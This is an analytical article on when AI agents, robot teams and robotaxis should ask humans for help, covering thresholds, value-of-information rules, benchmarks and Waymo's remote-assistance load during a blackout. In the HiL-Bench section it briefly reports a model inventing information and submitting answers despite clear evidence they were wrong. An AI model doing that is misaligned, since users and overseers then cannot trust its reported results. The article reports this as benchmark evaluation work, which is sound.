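A team could handle cases where every agent expects to fail by also testing how bad the expected result is. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna et al., 2021) uses such a test for a single robot that learns from a human supervisor. The robot estimates its chance of completing the task, with later success counting for less, and asks for help when the estimate is low. It also asks when several versions of its policy propose different actions, which suggests that the situation is unfamiliar. Hoque and colleagues argue that testing for unfamiliarity is not enough, because a robot may still fail in a familiar situation if the task requires great precision.

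HARP could similarly ask for help when the team's Q-value drops below a set level. But a Q-value counts only future rewards, so it may also fall as the team collects them. An estimate of the chance of winning, like the one in ThriftyDAgger, would avoid this problem.

### The ten-value queue

The HARP paper gives two different rules for when the group variance is high enough for the agents to ask for help. In the text, they ask when the variance exceeds the maximum in a queue of past values, which held ten values in the experiments. In the algorithm, they ask when it reaches a constant $\epsilon$. Perhaps $\epsilon$ is shorthand for the queue's maximum, but a fixed threshold would behave very differently.

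Unlike a fixed threshold, the queue isn't affected by the scale of the rewards, because larger rewards raise the ten old values as much as the new one.

However, the queue also leads to requests when nothing is wrong. If successive values are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, the newest of eleven values is the highest with probability 1/11, or about 9%. *Record statistics of a strongly correlated time series* (Godrèche, Majumdar and Schehr, 2017) gives the general result for independent values that the $k$-th value is the highest so far with probability $1/k$, whatever distribution the values come from. So a team whose group variance barely fluctuates would ask as often as one whose group variance fluctuates widely.

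In a 60-step battle, this would produce four or five needless requests after the queue had filled, and about two more if the agents could also ask while it was filling. The length of the queue therefore implicitly controls how often the agents ask. A queue of 19 values would reduce the rate to 5%, and a queue of 99 to 1%.

Real group variances are unlikely to be exchangeable, because a battle changes little from one step to the next. At the other extreme is a random walk, in which each value equals the previous one plus a random change that is equally likely to be up or down. The chance that a new value exceeds the last ten is then

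$$\binom{20}{10} \Big/ 2^{20} \approx 17.6\%$$

That is nearly twice the rate for exchangeable values. The requests also come in runs. *Record Statistics for Multiple Random Walks* (2012) explains that once a random walk has reached a new high, the next value is higher still with probability 1/2. With independent values and a ten-value queue, the chance of a second request straight after the first is only 1/12. Godrèche and colleagues expect weak correlation to matter little in a long series, but ten steps of a battle may be too few for this to hold.

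The agents ask at every step if the group variance rises steadily and never ask if it falls steadily. In the StarCraft trials, people intervened on from 2.61% of steps on one map to around 20% on others. A rate near 20% may reflect real trouble, but a variance that merely drifts up and down could produce almost as many requests.

The queue also adapts to a lasting rise in variance. Suppose the group variance has stayed near 1, then jumps to about 5 and fluctuates independently around that level. The agents ask immediately. At the next step, the queue contains one high value and nine low ones, so the chance of another request is 1/2. It falls to 1/3 at the step after that, and after ten steps it is back to 1/11. The agents then ask no more often than they did before the jump, even if the early requests went unanswered or the answers didn't help.

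One extreme value can also mask later problems. After a spike to 20, a rise from 1 to 8 won't prompt a request until the 20 has left the queue.

### Other ways to set the threshold

Suppose the last ten group variances were all 1.4 or lower, and a real problem begins at step 3 and ends after step 8. Four rules would respond as follows:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
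| Group variance | 1.5 | 1.2 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 3.8 | 2.7 | 3.9 | 1.1 |
| Above the last ten values | ask | – | ask | – | ask | – | – | – | – |
| Above a fixed level of 3 | – | – | ask | ask | ask | ask | – | ask | – |
| Above the 95th percentile of a long record (here 1.6) | – | – | ask | ask | ask | ask | ask | ask | – |
| Start above 3, end below 2 | – | – | ask | help | help | help | help | help | end |

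With a fixed threshold, the agents keep asking as long as the signal stays above it, but someone has to choose the threshold well. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, object that a learning agent with a fixed threshold keeps asking about situations it has already mastered. This objection is weaker for HARP, whose agents no longer learn once deployed.

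One way to choose the threshold is to start from the amount of help available. In ThriftyDAgger, the supervisor specifies the share of steps on which the robot may ask, such as 5%. For 5%, Hoque and colleagues set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the scores from all the states the robot has visited. Because this record is much longer than ten steps, brief trouble hardly changes the threshold. The robot applies the same percentile separately to unfamiliarity and to risk, and either can prompt a request, so the actual share could approach 10% even under familiar conditions.

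Limiting how often an agent asks for help doesn't limit the person's time to the same extent. Cai and colleagues set their threshold for asking at the 95th percentile, but in a driving simulator the expert supplied 24% of the training data, partly because each time it took over, it kept control until the agent's action was close to its own. The trained agent completed 82% of its test drives alone, compared with 58% for an agent trained with ThriftyDAgger. Both methods use percentiles, so the difference is probably due more to what they measure. Cai and colleagues' agent learns to predict when the expert would act differently. The expert was itself a trained network, so the results don't show how well the method predicts a person's decisions.

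A person also loses time whenever control changes hands. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, define the burden on a supervisor as

$$B = L \cdot C + D$$

where $C$ is the number of switches between robot and human control, $L$ is the time each switch takes, and $D$ is the time the person spends acting. Ten takeovers of two actions each involve 20 switches, and two takeovers of ten actions each involve only four. If a switch takes as long as five actions, the burden is 120 in the first case and 40 in the second, although the person performs 20 actions in both.

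LazyDAgger reduces the number of switches by using one threshold to start help and a lower one to end it. In the table, this keeps the person involved at step 7, when the group variance briefly dips to 2.7. On three simulated control tasks, it needed 60% fewer switches on average than SafeDAgger, an earlier method with a single threshold. The second threshold may not account for the whole reduction, because LazyDAgger also adds random noise to the supervisor's actions and ends help based on the actual difference between the robot's action and the supervisor's. HARP has no threshold for ending help, but a lower one could determine when the team returns to its learned grouping after a person has changed it.

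Correlation over time remains a problem for any threshold based on individual steps. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) describes a threshold based on whole runs of a two-armed robot. The researchers smooth the warning score, record its highest value in each normal run, and choose a threshold that only a small share of those runs exceed. A HARP team could do the same with 100 ordinary battles. If five of them exceeded the threshold, the team could expect a needless request in about one ordinary battle in twenty, instead of several in every battle. But the researchers warn that robot data are correlated over time and that worn hardware or changed surroundings can alter the scores, so the rate of needless requests isn't strictly guaranteed at deployment.

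Thresholds based only on past scores also don't reflect whether the agents needed the help they asked for. *ConformalDAgger*, the method in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024), uses the expert's actions to recalibrate the robot's uncertainty during deployment. The robot asks for help when its uncertainty is large, but the person may occasionally step in without being asked, which can expose mistakes that the robot was confident about. HARP's queue, by contrast, contains only group variances, so a pointless request doesn't make the agents less likely to ask again in the same situation.

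## Asking only when help is likely to make a difference

Neither HARP's trigger nor HULA's considers what a person could do about the situation. The alternative is to ask when the expected improvement is worth more than the request costs:

$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid \text{help}] - \mathbb{E}[R \mid \text{no help}] > c$$

The cost of asking, $c$, covers the person's time and any delay to the task, in the same units as the return.

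Suppose a robot earns 20 if it crosses an icy bridge and 0 if it slips, with equal chance, so its expected return is 10 and the variance is 100. A remote operator would face the same ice with the same wheels, so the expected return with help is also 10. At a later junction, the robot will earn either 4 or 6 with equal chance. Its expected return there is 5 and the variance is only 1, but an operator with a map knows a route that earns 9. If each request reduces the return by 1, the robot gains 3 by asking at the junction and loses 1 by asking at the bridge. A variance threshold cannot produce the right choice in both places, because any threshold low enough to prompt a request at the junction also prompts one at the bridge.

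The rule also covers an agent that is certain to fail, a case that a variance trigger misses. If help would raise the agent's return from 0 to 8, it should ask as long as the penalty for asking is below 8. But the rule doesn't help an agent plan. An agent that applies it only at its current position will still miss routes that are worth taking only with help, as HULA did in the shortcut world.

### Putting numbers on a question

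*When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026) works through the rule for a simulated robot arm that has failed at a task. The robot can act on its own diagnosis or ask a person what went wrong. The right repair costs 1, and a wrong one adds 10 because the robot has to undo it and start again. If $p$ is the probability that the diagnosis is right, acting costs $11 - 10p$ on average.

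A question costs 3. The person names the true cause 80% of the time and a wrong one 5% of the time. The other 15% of answers are too vague to use, and the robot then falls back on its own diagnosis. The average cost of asking is therefore

$$3 + 0.8 \times 1 + 0.15\,(11 - 10p) + 0.05 \times 11 = 6 - 1.5p$$

The two costs are equal when $p$ is about 0.59, so the robot should ask if its diagnosis is less reliable than that. This threshold would rise to 0.82 if a question cost 1 and fall to 0.24 if it cost 6. If a question cost 10, the robot should never ask.

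The limit also depends on the helper. If the person named the true cause only half the time and a wrong one 35% of the time, the robot should ask only when $p$ is below 0.24. If the robot could spot every wrong answer and use its own diagnosis instead, the original limit would rise from 0.59 to 0.63. So an agent with a good acceptance rule can ask a little more often.

Pathak and Krishna gave this choice to six open vision-language models with 7 to 16 billion parameters. None adjusted how often it asked according to the cost of a question. Three asked every time or almost every time, and one asked in only 19–29% of episodes, even when the cost was low and its own diagnoses were poor. The models' stated confidence did not predict whether they were right. Pathak and Krishna conclude that designers should base the decision to ask on measured accuracy and stated costs.

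Asking still helped. Four of the models reached 0.70–0.81 accuracy when they asked, but none of them did better alone than always guessing the most common cause. However, the simulated person used the same words in its answers as the list of options. When the answers described the cause more naturally, one model's accuracy fell from 0.79 to 0.54.

The expected return without help should also be based on the best the robot can do alone. When an object slipped from the gripper, classifiers trained on camera images correctly identified the cause about 55% of the time, while one trained on the robot's force readings did so 99% of the time. Letting a model read a summary of those readings carried a penalty of 0.5. When the penalty for asking a question was 6 or more, reading the summary was the best choice for four of the six models.

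A question can help only if some answer would change what the agent does. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses this principle to decide when language-model agents should question a user. The agent estimates how likely each possible user preference is, simulates the answers to a question, and works out the value of its best action after each answer. The question's value is the average of those values minus the value of the best action without asking. The agent asks the question with the highest value if that value exceeds the penalty for asking.

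For example, suppose an agent is 60% sure that a user wants the cheaper of two flights, and it scores 1 for booking the right flight and 0 for the wrong one. Booking the cheaper flight now has an expected score of 0.6. Asking a question that settles the matter raises this to 1, a gain of 0.4. Asking which meal the user would like gains nothing if neither flight serves one, even if the agent is just as unsure about the meal. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) similarly argues that a fixed threshold on the probability that a user needs help may not be the best rule unless the benefit of asking rises with that probability.

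Dong and colleagues' method matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. In a guessing game with a penalty of 0.05 per question, it scored 5.01, against 3.65 for the best alternative. When the penalty was 0.20, it scored −0.96, worse than the 0 an agent would have scored by asking nothing. It may have asked too many questions because it relies on the language model's own probabilities, which were less accurate for the game's medical cases.

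Whether to ask also depends on how long an answer may take. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers an agent that can search for a missing requirement itself or send a question to a person who may be busy. The best policy is to search until a set number of attempts have failed and then ask. In one example, the agent should ask at once if submitting a question costs 1.5 or less, after one failure if it costs 3, and after six failures if it costs 60. While it waits for the answer, it should keep searching as long as the chance of success times the saving from not needing the answer is large enough to justify another search.

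### Learning the benefit from past missions

Outside such worked examples, the agent is not given the expected return with help and has to learn it from experience. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues estimate it from records of earlier missions. Their robot explores tunnels and similar spaces by itself, and a remote operator can place a waypoint to lead it out of trouble.

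The researchers trained the asking rule offline, using only logs from 134 simulated missions. At each step, a neural network takes in the robot's recent movement, the area it has explored, the time since its last request and a map of nearby obstacles. The network outputs two Q-values, one for carrying on alone and one for asking, and the robot chooses the option with the higher value. Two other outputs predict how much progress the robot will make alone and how useful an intervention would be.

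The correct answers for both predictions come from the logs, which record the area explored while the robot drove itself and the area gained after each intervention. The predictions affect whether the robot asks only indirectly. They share most of the network with the Q-values, so learning to make them also improves the information the Q-values depend on.

The Q-values themselves learn from this reward:

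| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| The explored area grows during a step | +1 |
| The explored area does not grow | −1 |
| The robot asks, the person intervenes and the area grows by $\Delta$ | $1 + 10/(1 + e^{-\Delta})$ |
| The robot asks and the person intervenes, but there is no progress | −1 |
| The robot asks, nobody intervenes and it makes progress anyway | −1 |
| The robot asks, nobody intervenes and it stays stuck | +1 |

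As printed, the reward for a successful intervention is between 6 and 11, however little progress the robot makes after getting help. The robot gets this reward even if it would have made the same progress alone, so the reward doesn't measure how much difference the help made.

Offline training may also lead the network to greatly overestimate the value of asking for help in open passages if the logs contain few such requests. Because the robot learns only from logs, it can't try asking there and correct the estimate. Jiang and colleagues therefore use conservative Q-learning, which adds a penalty during training that lowers high values for actions the logs rarely contain.

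For the simulated trials, the researchers built artificial helpers from an earlier study of 27 operators. One model learned to place waypoints as the novices did, and another as the experts did. Both respond to a request immediately, which real people often don't.

The researchers ran 100 simulated missions, half with expert helpers and half with novices. They compared the learned rule with fixed thresholds that prompted a request when the robot had barely moved for 12 seconds or had explored nothing new for 10. With experts, the robot explored 232 m² under the learned rule and 199 m² under the thresholds. With novices, the figures were 217 and 190 m². Under a simpler rule, the robot asked for help whenever its predicted progress without help was below 0.2 and the predicted usefulness of help was above 0.2. It then explored 219 m² with experts and 205 m² with novices.

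Jiang and colleagues also trained versions without one or both of the predictions. With novice helpers and neither prediction, the robot explored 199 m². Predicting only its own progress raised this to 216 m², while predicting only the usefulness of help raised it to 204 m². With novices, most of the gain in area therefore came from recognising when the robot could manage alone. With experts, the two predictions contributed about equally.

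The researchers also came close to measuring the benefit of help directly by replaying 40 randomly chosen states, each with and without an intervention. The robot explored 7.7 m² more with help on average (95% confidence interval 6.5 to 9.0 m²). But a rule for when to ask is useful only if the benefit varies from state to state, and an average doesn't show how much it varies.

Twenty people then supervised a real four-legged robot, a Boston Dynamics Spot, as it explored an outdoor area. They also had to check the objects it detected, so they couldn't watch it all the time. Each person completed three ten-minute sessions:

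| | No alerts | Fixed thresholds | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explored area | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Alerts per session | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts that led to a successful intervention | – | 47% | 63% |
| Workload score (lower is better) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |
| Recovery time after an alert | – | 14.0 s | 11.0 s |
| Trust score | 3.35 | 3.73 | 3.48 |

The differences between the learned rule and the thresholds were statistically significant except in recovery time and trust, even though the rule had trained only in simulation. The study used a single robot, and most participants were novices. It compared the learned rule with thresholds that detect a stuck robot, so it doesn't show whether the rule would outperform an uncertainty trigger such as HULA's.

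### A direct comparison with an uncertainty trigger

*Policy Optimization Under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy*, by Xue, An and Yan, presents AGSA, a method for deciding when an agent that is still in training should hand control to a person. A separate network estimates the long-term value of handing over, $Q_g(s,1)$, and of leaving the agent in charge, $Q_g(s,0)$, and calls the person when the first is higher.

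The network learns from the person's judgements. After each request, the person marks whether it was justified, and after each intervention, they compare it with their previous one. Xue and colleagues assume that someone who controls the agent badly can still tell a good intervention from a bad one.

Four moments from a simulated drive illustrate the weakness of using uncertainty to decide when to ask for help. The car is pointing in a dangerous direction at the second and third moments, but the uncertainty trigger is unlikely to call for help at the second. According to the paper, an agent's uncertainty about a dangerous place can fall after a few visits, even though the place is as dangerous as before.

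One drive is weak evidence, but the researchers also replaced AGSA's trigger with one based on disagreement in an ensemble and left the rest of the method unchanged. On three simulated walking and running robots, the average normalised scores fell from 94 to 81, from 118 to 18 and from 87 to 22. In these tests, trained networks replaced the people, and the researchers simulated human judgements using the environment's rewards and learned values.

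The scores measure how well each agent performed alone after training. A trigger that produces poor training experience might still choose good moments to ask at deployment, so the scores are only indirect evidence against HULA or HARP. In a driving test with real people, AGSA's cars completed 40% of their test drives, while those trained with EnsembleDAgger, an uncertainty-triggered method, completed none. But EnsembleDAgger also learns by imitating the person, so the trigger may not account for the whole difference.

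### Language models and missing information

When a language-model agent needs help, it often needs a fact that only the user knows. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, test whether agents ask for such facts. They took 300 programming and database tasks and made three to five essential details in each missing, vague or contradictory. One database task, for example, is to count quick pit stops, with no definition of "quick".

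The agent discovers many of these gaps only after it starts work. It can question a simulated person, which is itself a language model. If a question targets a gap, the agent receives the missing detail, and otherwise it learns only that the question was irrelevant. The benchmark scores the questions as follows:

$$\text{Precision} = \frac{\text{relevant questions}}{\text{questions asked}} \qquad \text{Recall} = \frac{\text{gaps resolved}}{\text{gaps in the task}}$$

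$$\text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2 \times \text{Precision} \times \text{Recall}}{\text{Precision} + \text{Recall}}$$

An agent that asks 50 questions and resolves four of five gaps has a recall of 80% but a precision of 8%. Its Ask-F1 is 14.5%, whereas the plain average of recall and precision is 44%. Ask-F1 is therefore high only if the agent resolves most of the gaps without asking many needless questions.

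In the main comparison of four models, each solved at least 86% of the database tasks when it had all the details. When the models had to ask for missing details, the best, Claude Opus 4.6, solved 39%. GPT-5.5 had the highest Ask-F1 in the paper's full list, at 53%, with precision and recall also at 53%. Claude Opus 4.6 didn't always ask for help when it noticed a problem. In 8 of 20 database failures where it pursued the wrong goal or invented information, it submitted its answer despite clear evidence that the answer was wrong.

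Newer models do much better. In December 2026, Muse Wonder led Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* with 79.7%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 (77.3%) and Grok 4.7 (76.0%), while GPT-5.5 had 39.7%. These appear to be the shares of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts, not Ask-F1 scores. Since an agent can hardly solve a task without filling in its missing information, the newer models must be finding many more of the gaps. The pass rate doesn't measure how many needless questions they ask.

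Trinh and colleagues also trained a model with 32 billion parameters to ask better questions. It received a reward of 0.3 for each question that found a gap, lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and at the end received a further reward equal to the share of gaps it had found. In a task with four gaps, finding a new one is therefore worth 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55. The penalty for taking up the person's attention is small by comparison, so asking a question raises the expected reward if the chance of finding a new gap is above about 15%.

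*HiL-Bench* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that training raised Ask-F1 by 28 percentage points on database tasks and 17 on programming tasks, and that pass rates also rose. Training on one kind of task also improved the model's questions on the other, so it had learned more than where one kind of task tends to have gaps. Each test set contained only 30 tasks.

Agents can also improve without training. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents an extra tool for asking questions and stronger instructions to use it. The pass rate of OpenAI's Codex rose from 7% to 53%, and its average number of questions rose from 0.5 to 4.7. The pass rate of Anthropic's Claude Code rose only from 3% to 15% with the best instructions found in the study.

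Telling an agent to ask more questions works on HiL-Bench because every missing detail is essential and the answers are designed to be correct. Real requests also leave out details that don't matter. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and Denton, 2026) removes information from tasks and runs agents on the altered versions to classify the gaps as critical, divergent or benign. Questions about benign gaps would count as relevant if Ask-F1 included those gaps, but they aren't worth asking under the expected-benefit rule.

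### What a team would need

The robot methods above estimate what help does for one agent. In a team, helping one agent can also change what the others achieve. Suppose two warehouse robots meet head-on in a narrow aisle and neither can pass. Each predicts a benefit of 10 from help, so both ask. Once a person backs one out, both are free, and answering the second request adds no benefit. Adding the two predictions gives 20, twice the real benefit.

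Separate predictions can also be too low. Suppose two robots must lift a shelf together and both are in the wrong place. Moving only one achieves nothing. Moving both might be worth 10, but neither robot would ask for help based on its own prediction.

A team therefore needs to predict the effect of help on the return of the whole team. If $S$ is the set of agents that the person helps, the benefit is

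$$\Delta(S) = \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{team}} \mid \text{help } S] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{team}} \mid \text{no help}]$$

If $\Delta(S)$ exceeds the cost for any set of agents $S$, the team should ask about the set for which it does so by the most. Five agents form 31 nonempty sets. The agents' own Q-values are a poor basis for predicting $\Delta(S)$, because training may divide the team value arbitrarily among the agents.

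*A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Wang, 2025) describes a method that intervenes on a single agent, because guiding every member of a large team is impractical for a person. The method uses a diagram of how the agents' decisions affect one another and chooses the intervention for its causal effect on the desired outcome. It does not determine when the team should ask for help.

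A simulator could provide the missing data by extending Jiang and colleagues' replay test. It would copy a team's state and run it without help, with help for each agent in turn, and with help for several agents at once. Comparing the team's returns across these runs would show how much each kind of help improved them. The simulator would also need a realistic model of what people suggest, like the artificial novices and experts.

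A person is most useful where HARP's critic is wrong or lacks information the person can see, but the critic's scores don't show where that is. The critic could score all 52 groupings of a five-agent team, and the difference between the best score and the current one would estimate how much regrouping could help. But if those scores were reliable, the team could switch to the best grouping without asking anyone.

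## Many agents, few people to answer

An agent that asks for help only when the benefit exceeds the cost, $c$, has to know $c$. If the agent had its own helper, $c$ could be fixed. When many agents share a few people, each answer also keeps other agents waiting, so $c$ depends on who else is in the queue.

### What one request costs

Singi and colleagues measured the cost of help by counting expert calls, which makes a two-second answer as expensive as a ten-minute one. A fuller cost per request is

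$$c = \kappa + sh + w(W + h) + \frac{F}{n}$$

Here $\kappa$ is the cost of interrupting the person, $s$ is their hourly pay and $h$ is the time an answer takes. The agent also waits in the queue for a time $W$, and each hour it is idle costs $w$. The cost of training the helpers and paying them while they wait for requests is $F$, which is spread over the $n$ requests they answer.

Suppose a helper earns 30 dollars an hour and takes 30 seconds to answer, and an idle robotaxi loses 20 dollars an hour. The answer costs 25 cents in pay. If the car first waits ten seconds for a free helper, its total idle time costs 22 cents. If it first waits ten minutes, its idle time costs 3.50 dollars. A company can reduce $F/n$ by keeping its helpers busier, but then the queue gets longer and $W$ rises.

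Driverless vehicles need remote staff on duty day and night. At Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, remote staff work 12-hour shifts (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). Remote assistants at the robotaxi company Waymo must pass a test for each type of request and recertify every six months. After a mistake, they need further training before they can return to live work, according to Waymo's letter to Senator Edward Markey. Staffing a single post for all 168 hours of the week takes at least four people on 40-hour contracts, so 70 posts would take nearly 300.

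### How many agents a pool can serve

Helpers can keep up only if the requests take less of their time than they have:

$$N \lambda h < m$$

$N$ is the number of agents, $\lambda$ is the number of requests each makes per hour, $h$ is the number of hours per answer, and $m$ is the number of helpers on duty.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the company had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. The assistants don't watch the cars. A car sends a request, someone from a shared pool answers it, and the car decides whether to use the advice. Waymo's letter says only that the advice arrives in "a matter of seconds" on average. Assuming each answer takes 30 seconds, 70 assistants can answer at most 8,400 requests an hour, or 2.8 per vehicle. The limit per vehicle would be 8.4 with ten-second answers and 1.4 with one-minute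 answers.

The fleet provided about 400,000 rides a week, or roughly 2,400 an hour. If each answer takes 30 seconds, the pool could give about 3.5 answers per ride. That seems more than enough for an average hour, but nobody outside the company can tell how much of that capacity the cars use.

In February 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey asked Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox how often their vehicles request help from remote staff. All seven refused to disclose it, according to his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*. His office argues that the public needs the figure to judge how autonomous the vehicles are. Waymo called its figures trade secrets and added that the raw number of requests means little because its cars resolve the vast majority before an assistant answers. A request may take up no staff time if the car resolves it alone, but the number of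 requests that assistants answer and the time each takes would show how close the staff are to their limit. Waymo didn't disclose those figures either.

The fleet has since grown, reaching 4,488 vehicles in November according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). If 70 assistants were still on duty, each would cover 64 vehicles, and the limit would be 1.9 requests per vehicle per hour. Waymo says its cars need help less often per mile as the software improves, so the staff may not have to grow as fast as the fleet.

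Waits can be long even below the limit, because requests sometimes arrive close together. If requests and answer times vary at random, one person who is busy 90% of the time and averages 30 seconds per answer keeps callers waiting four and a half minutes on average. In a pool of 70 people who are just as busy, the average wait is only about a second, because someone is usually free. Waymo's shared pool therefore keeps waits much shorter than giving each assistant 43 cars of their own would. But this advantage depends on the cars needing help at different times.

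HARP's agents would ask far too often for such a pool. In some of the StarCraft trials, people intervened on around 20% of steps. If a step lasted one second and an answer took ten, a single team would keep two people fully occupied. A simulated battle can pause while someone answers, and warehouse robots can often stop safely, but a car that stops in traffic obstructs other drivers.

### The San Francisco blackout

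On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask an assistant to confirm that they should cross. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the outage caused a surge in requests for confirmation. The backlog delayed the answers, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

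City supervisors questioned Waymo at a hearing in March 2026. Its representatives said that the cars had coped at first, but that requests overloaded the system in the evening as the cars met more dark junctions, The Voice of San Francisco reported. Just over 800 cars had entered the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., and Waymo's data showed 1,593 stoppages of at least two minutes there, about two per car. Workers had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, and Waymo vehicles delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. One member of the city's emergency staff spent 53 minutes on hold on Waymo's hotline for first responders.

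This would have been hard to predict from the average load. If 800 cars each make one request, spread evenly over an hour, answering them at 30 seconds each takes less than a tenth of 70 assistants' time. If all 800 ask at the same moment, the hourly average is the same, but the last car gets its answer after six minutes and 520 cars wait more than two minutes, even if every assistant is free and no other city needs help. A power cut affects every car in the area at once, and each car again at its next junction.

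A jam can also create more requests. Smith points out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some stalled robotaxis were blocking others. An assistant who answers requests in order of arrival may release a car that can't move because the car blocking it is still waiting for help. Smith suspected that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests could make the delays much worse than a staff shortage alone would.

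Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the trouble looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. The cars stopped and asked for help as designed, but making them ask at dark traffic lights was itself a design choice, which Waymo has since changed. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, reported from the hearing that the company can now notify the whole fleet of a regional outage, so that cars can cross dark junctions without asking. One message can replace hundreds of answers because the cars are all asking the same question, but a wrong message misleads the whole fleet.

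Waymo also introduced a system for ranking problems by urgency and gave its hotline staff more training, but SFCTA notes that Waymo wouldn't say when it would increase its capacity to respond. Zoox, another robotaxi company, can reduce the number of vehicles in service when its helpers are too busy, according to its letter to Markey. That limits new demand for help, but cars already on the road when the power goes out may still need it.

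Disabled Waymos were probably partly to blame for heavy congestion on 4 July 2026, according to SFist's *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (2026), and the mayor asked state regulators for rules on robotaxis during large events and emergencies. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* reported that California banned the cars from its freeways in November after several incidents. Waymo then recalled the whole fleet because cars had entered closed freeway lanes and had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. The second fault is especially relevant to blackouts, when police often direct traffic at dark junctions and a car that no longer asks for help there has to interpret the officer's signals by itself.

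### Searching, working or asking

Language-model agents can also overload the person they work for. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* sets a limit on how many times a single agent should search before it asks, and also considers several agents that share one person. Each agent has some work it can do immediately but lacks one piece of information, such as the latest acceptable delivery date for a purchase. In each period, the agent can either work or search old records for the answer, even while a question is waiting. The person is available only in some periods and answers at most one question in each. The agents try to minimise the total penalty for delays, searches, interruptions and answers.

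The records may not contain the answer. If $p$ is the probability that they do, and $\alpha$ is the probability that one search then finds it, the chance that the next search succeeds after $k$ failures is

$$q(k) = \frac{p\,\alpha\,(1-\alpha)^k}{1 - p + p\,(1-\alpha)^k}$$

For $p = 0.6$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the first search has a 0.30 chance of success, the second 0.21 and the third 0.14. The chance falls because every failure makes it more likely that the answer isn't there.

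An agent with other work to do should sometimes ask earlier than an idle one, because the person can answer while the agent works, whereas searching takes time away from that work. In one example, giving the agent one period of work raises the probability that a person has to answer from 50% to 75%. Letting agents withdraw a question after a successful search can have a similar effect, because asking early is then less likely to waste the person's time. In the same example, this also raises the probability from 50% to 75%, but reduces the total cost from 3.60 to 3.55. Agents that ask more often may therefore be making better use of the person, which gives some support to Waymo's objection to counting raw requests.

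When several questions are waiting, an obvious approach is to score each one by its urgency and the chance that a search will answer it, and then take the highest score first. The paper proves that no score based on each task alone always gives the best order. Its example has a person who is always available and three tasks with no other work left:

| Task | Cost of delay per period | Chance that a search finds the answer |
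|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 75% |
| B | 1 | 10% |
| C | 0.5 | 0% |

If only A and B are waiting, the person should answer A first, for an expected total cost of 6.10, compared with 6.14 for answering B first. If C is also waiting, the person should answer B first, for an expected total cost of 7.36, compared with 7.65 for answering A first. If the person starts with A, B's search will probably fail, and both B and C will still need answers. If the person starts with B, A will probably find its own answer, which leaves the person free to help C. A and B are the same in both cases, so no fixed pair of scores can put them in the right order both times.

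Finding the best plan exactly takes too long with many tasks, because the number of possible combinations grows exponentially. The paper's Pairwise Coordination Policy instead solves the problem for each task alone and for each pair. If $V_i$ is the lowest expected cost of task $i$ when it has a person to itself, and $V_{ij}$ is the lowest cost of tasks $i$ and $j$ when they share one, then sharing adds

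$$\Delta_{ij} = V_{ij} - V_i - V_j$$

The policy estimates the total future cost as the sum of all the $V_i$ plus the sum of $\Delta_{ij}$ over all pairs. In each period, it looks for the plan with the lowest sum of immediate and estimated future costs. For example, suppose only the person can unblock two tasks, whose delays cost 4 and 1 per period, and the person is available half the time. The less urgent task waits two extra periods on average, so $\Delta_{ij} = 2$. A set of 48 tasks has 1,128 pairs, which a personal computer can process in about a second.

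In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks each, the policy's cost was on average 0.07% above the optimum, and 1.87% above it in the worst case. Its average cost was 18% lower than always asking about the most urgent task, 29% lower than searching once before asking, and 31% lower than asking in random order. Most of this reduction came from choosing well between searching and asking, not from the pairwise calculation. A simpler policy that ignored the effect of sharing was within 1.24% of the optimum on average, and the pairwise policy's cost was only 1.1% lower. With 48 tasks, that difference rose to 12%, so the pairwise calculation matters more when many agents share one person.

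The researchers also had language-model agents choose suppliers, with four tasks per person. When the person was available only a quarter of the time and searches were expensive, the pairwise policy cost 11% less on average than the simpler one. Its agents asked three questions per set of tasks instead of four, because a successful search by one agent left more of the person's time for the others. When searches were expensive but the person was always available, both policies cost the same. Each setting had only ten sets of tasks and the savings varied widely, but the 11% average was similar to the 9.4% the model had predicted.

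All these results assume every answer is correct, which a non-expert can't guarantee. If 80% of answers were right, and the agents caught every wrong one and asked again, each problem would take 1.25 answers on average, and Waymo's limit would fall from 2.8 requests per vehicle per hour to about 2.2. If the agents didn't catch the wrong answers, the queue would move as quickly as if every answer were right, but the agents would act on bad advice, as a Waymo did when it passed a stopped school bus. The model also assumes each answer settles only one question, so it can't represent a blackout in which one message could help hundreds of cars.

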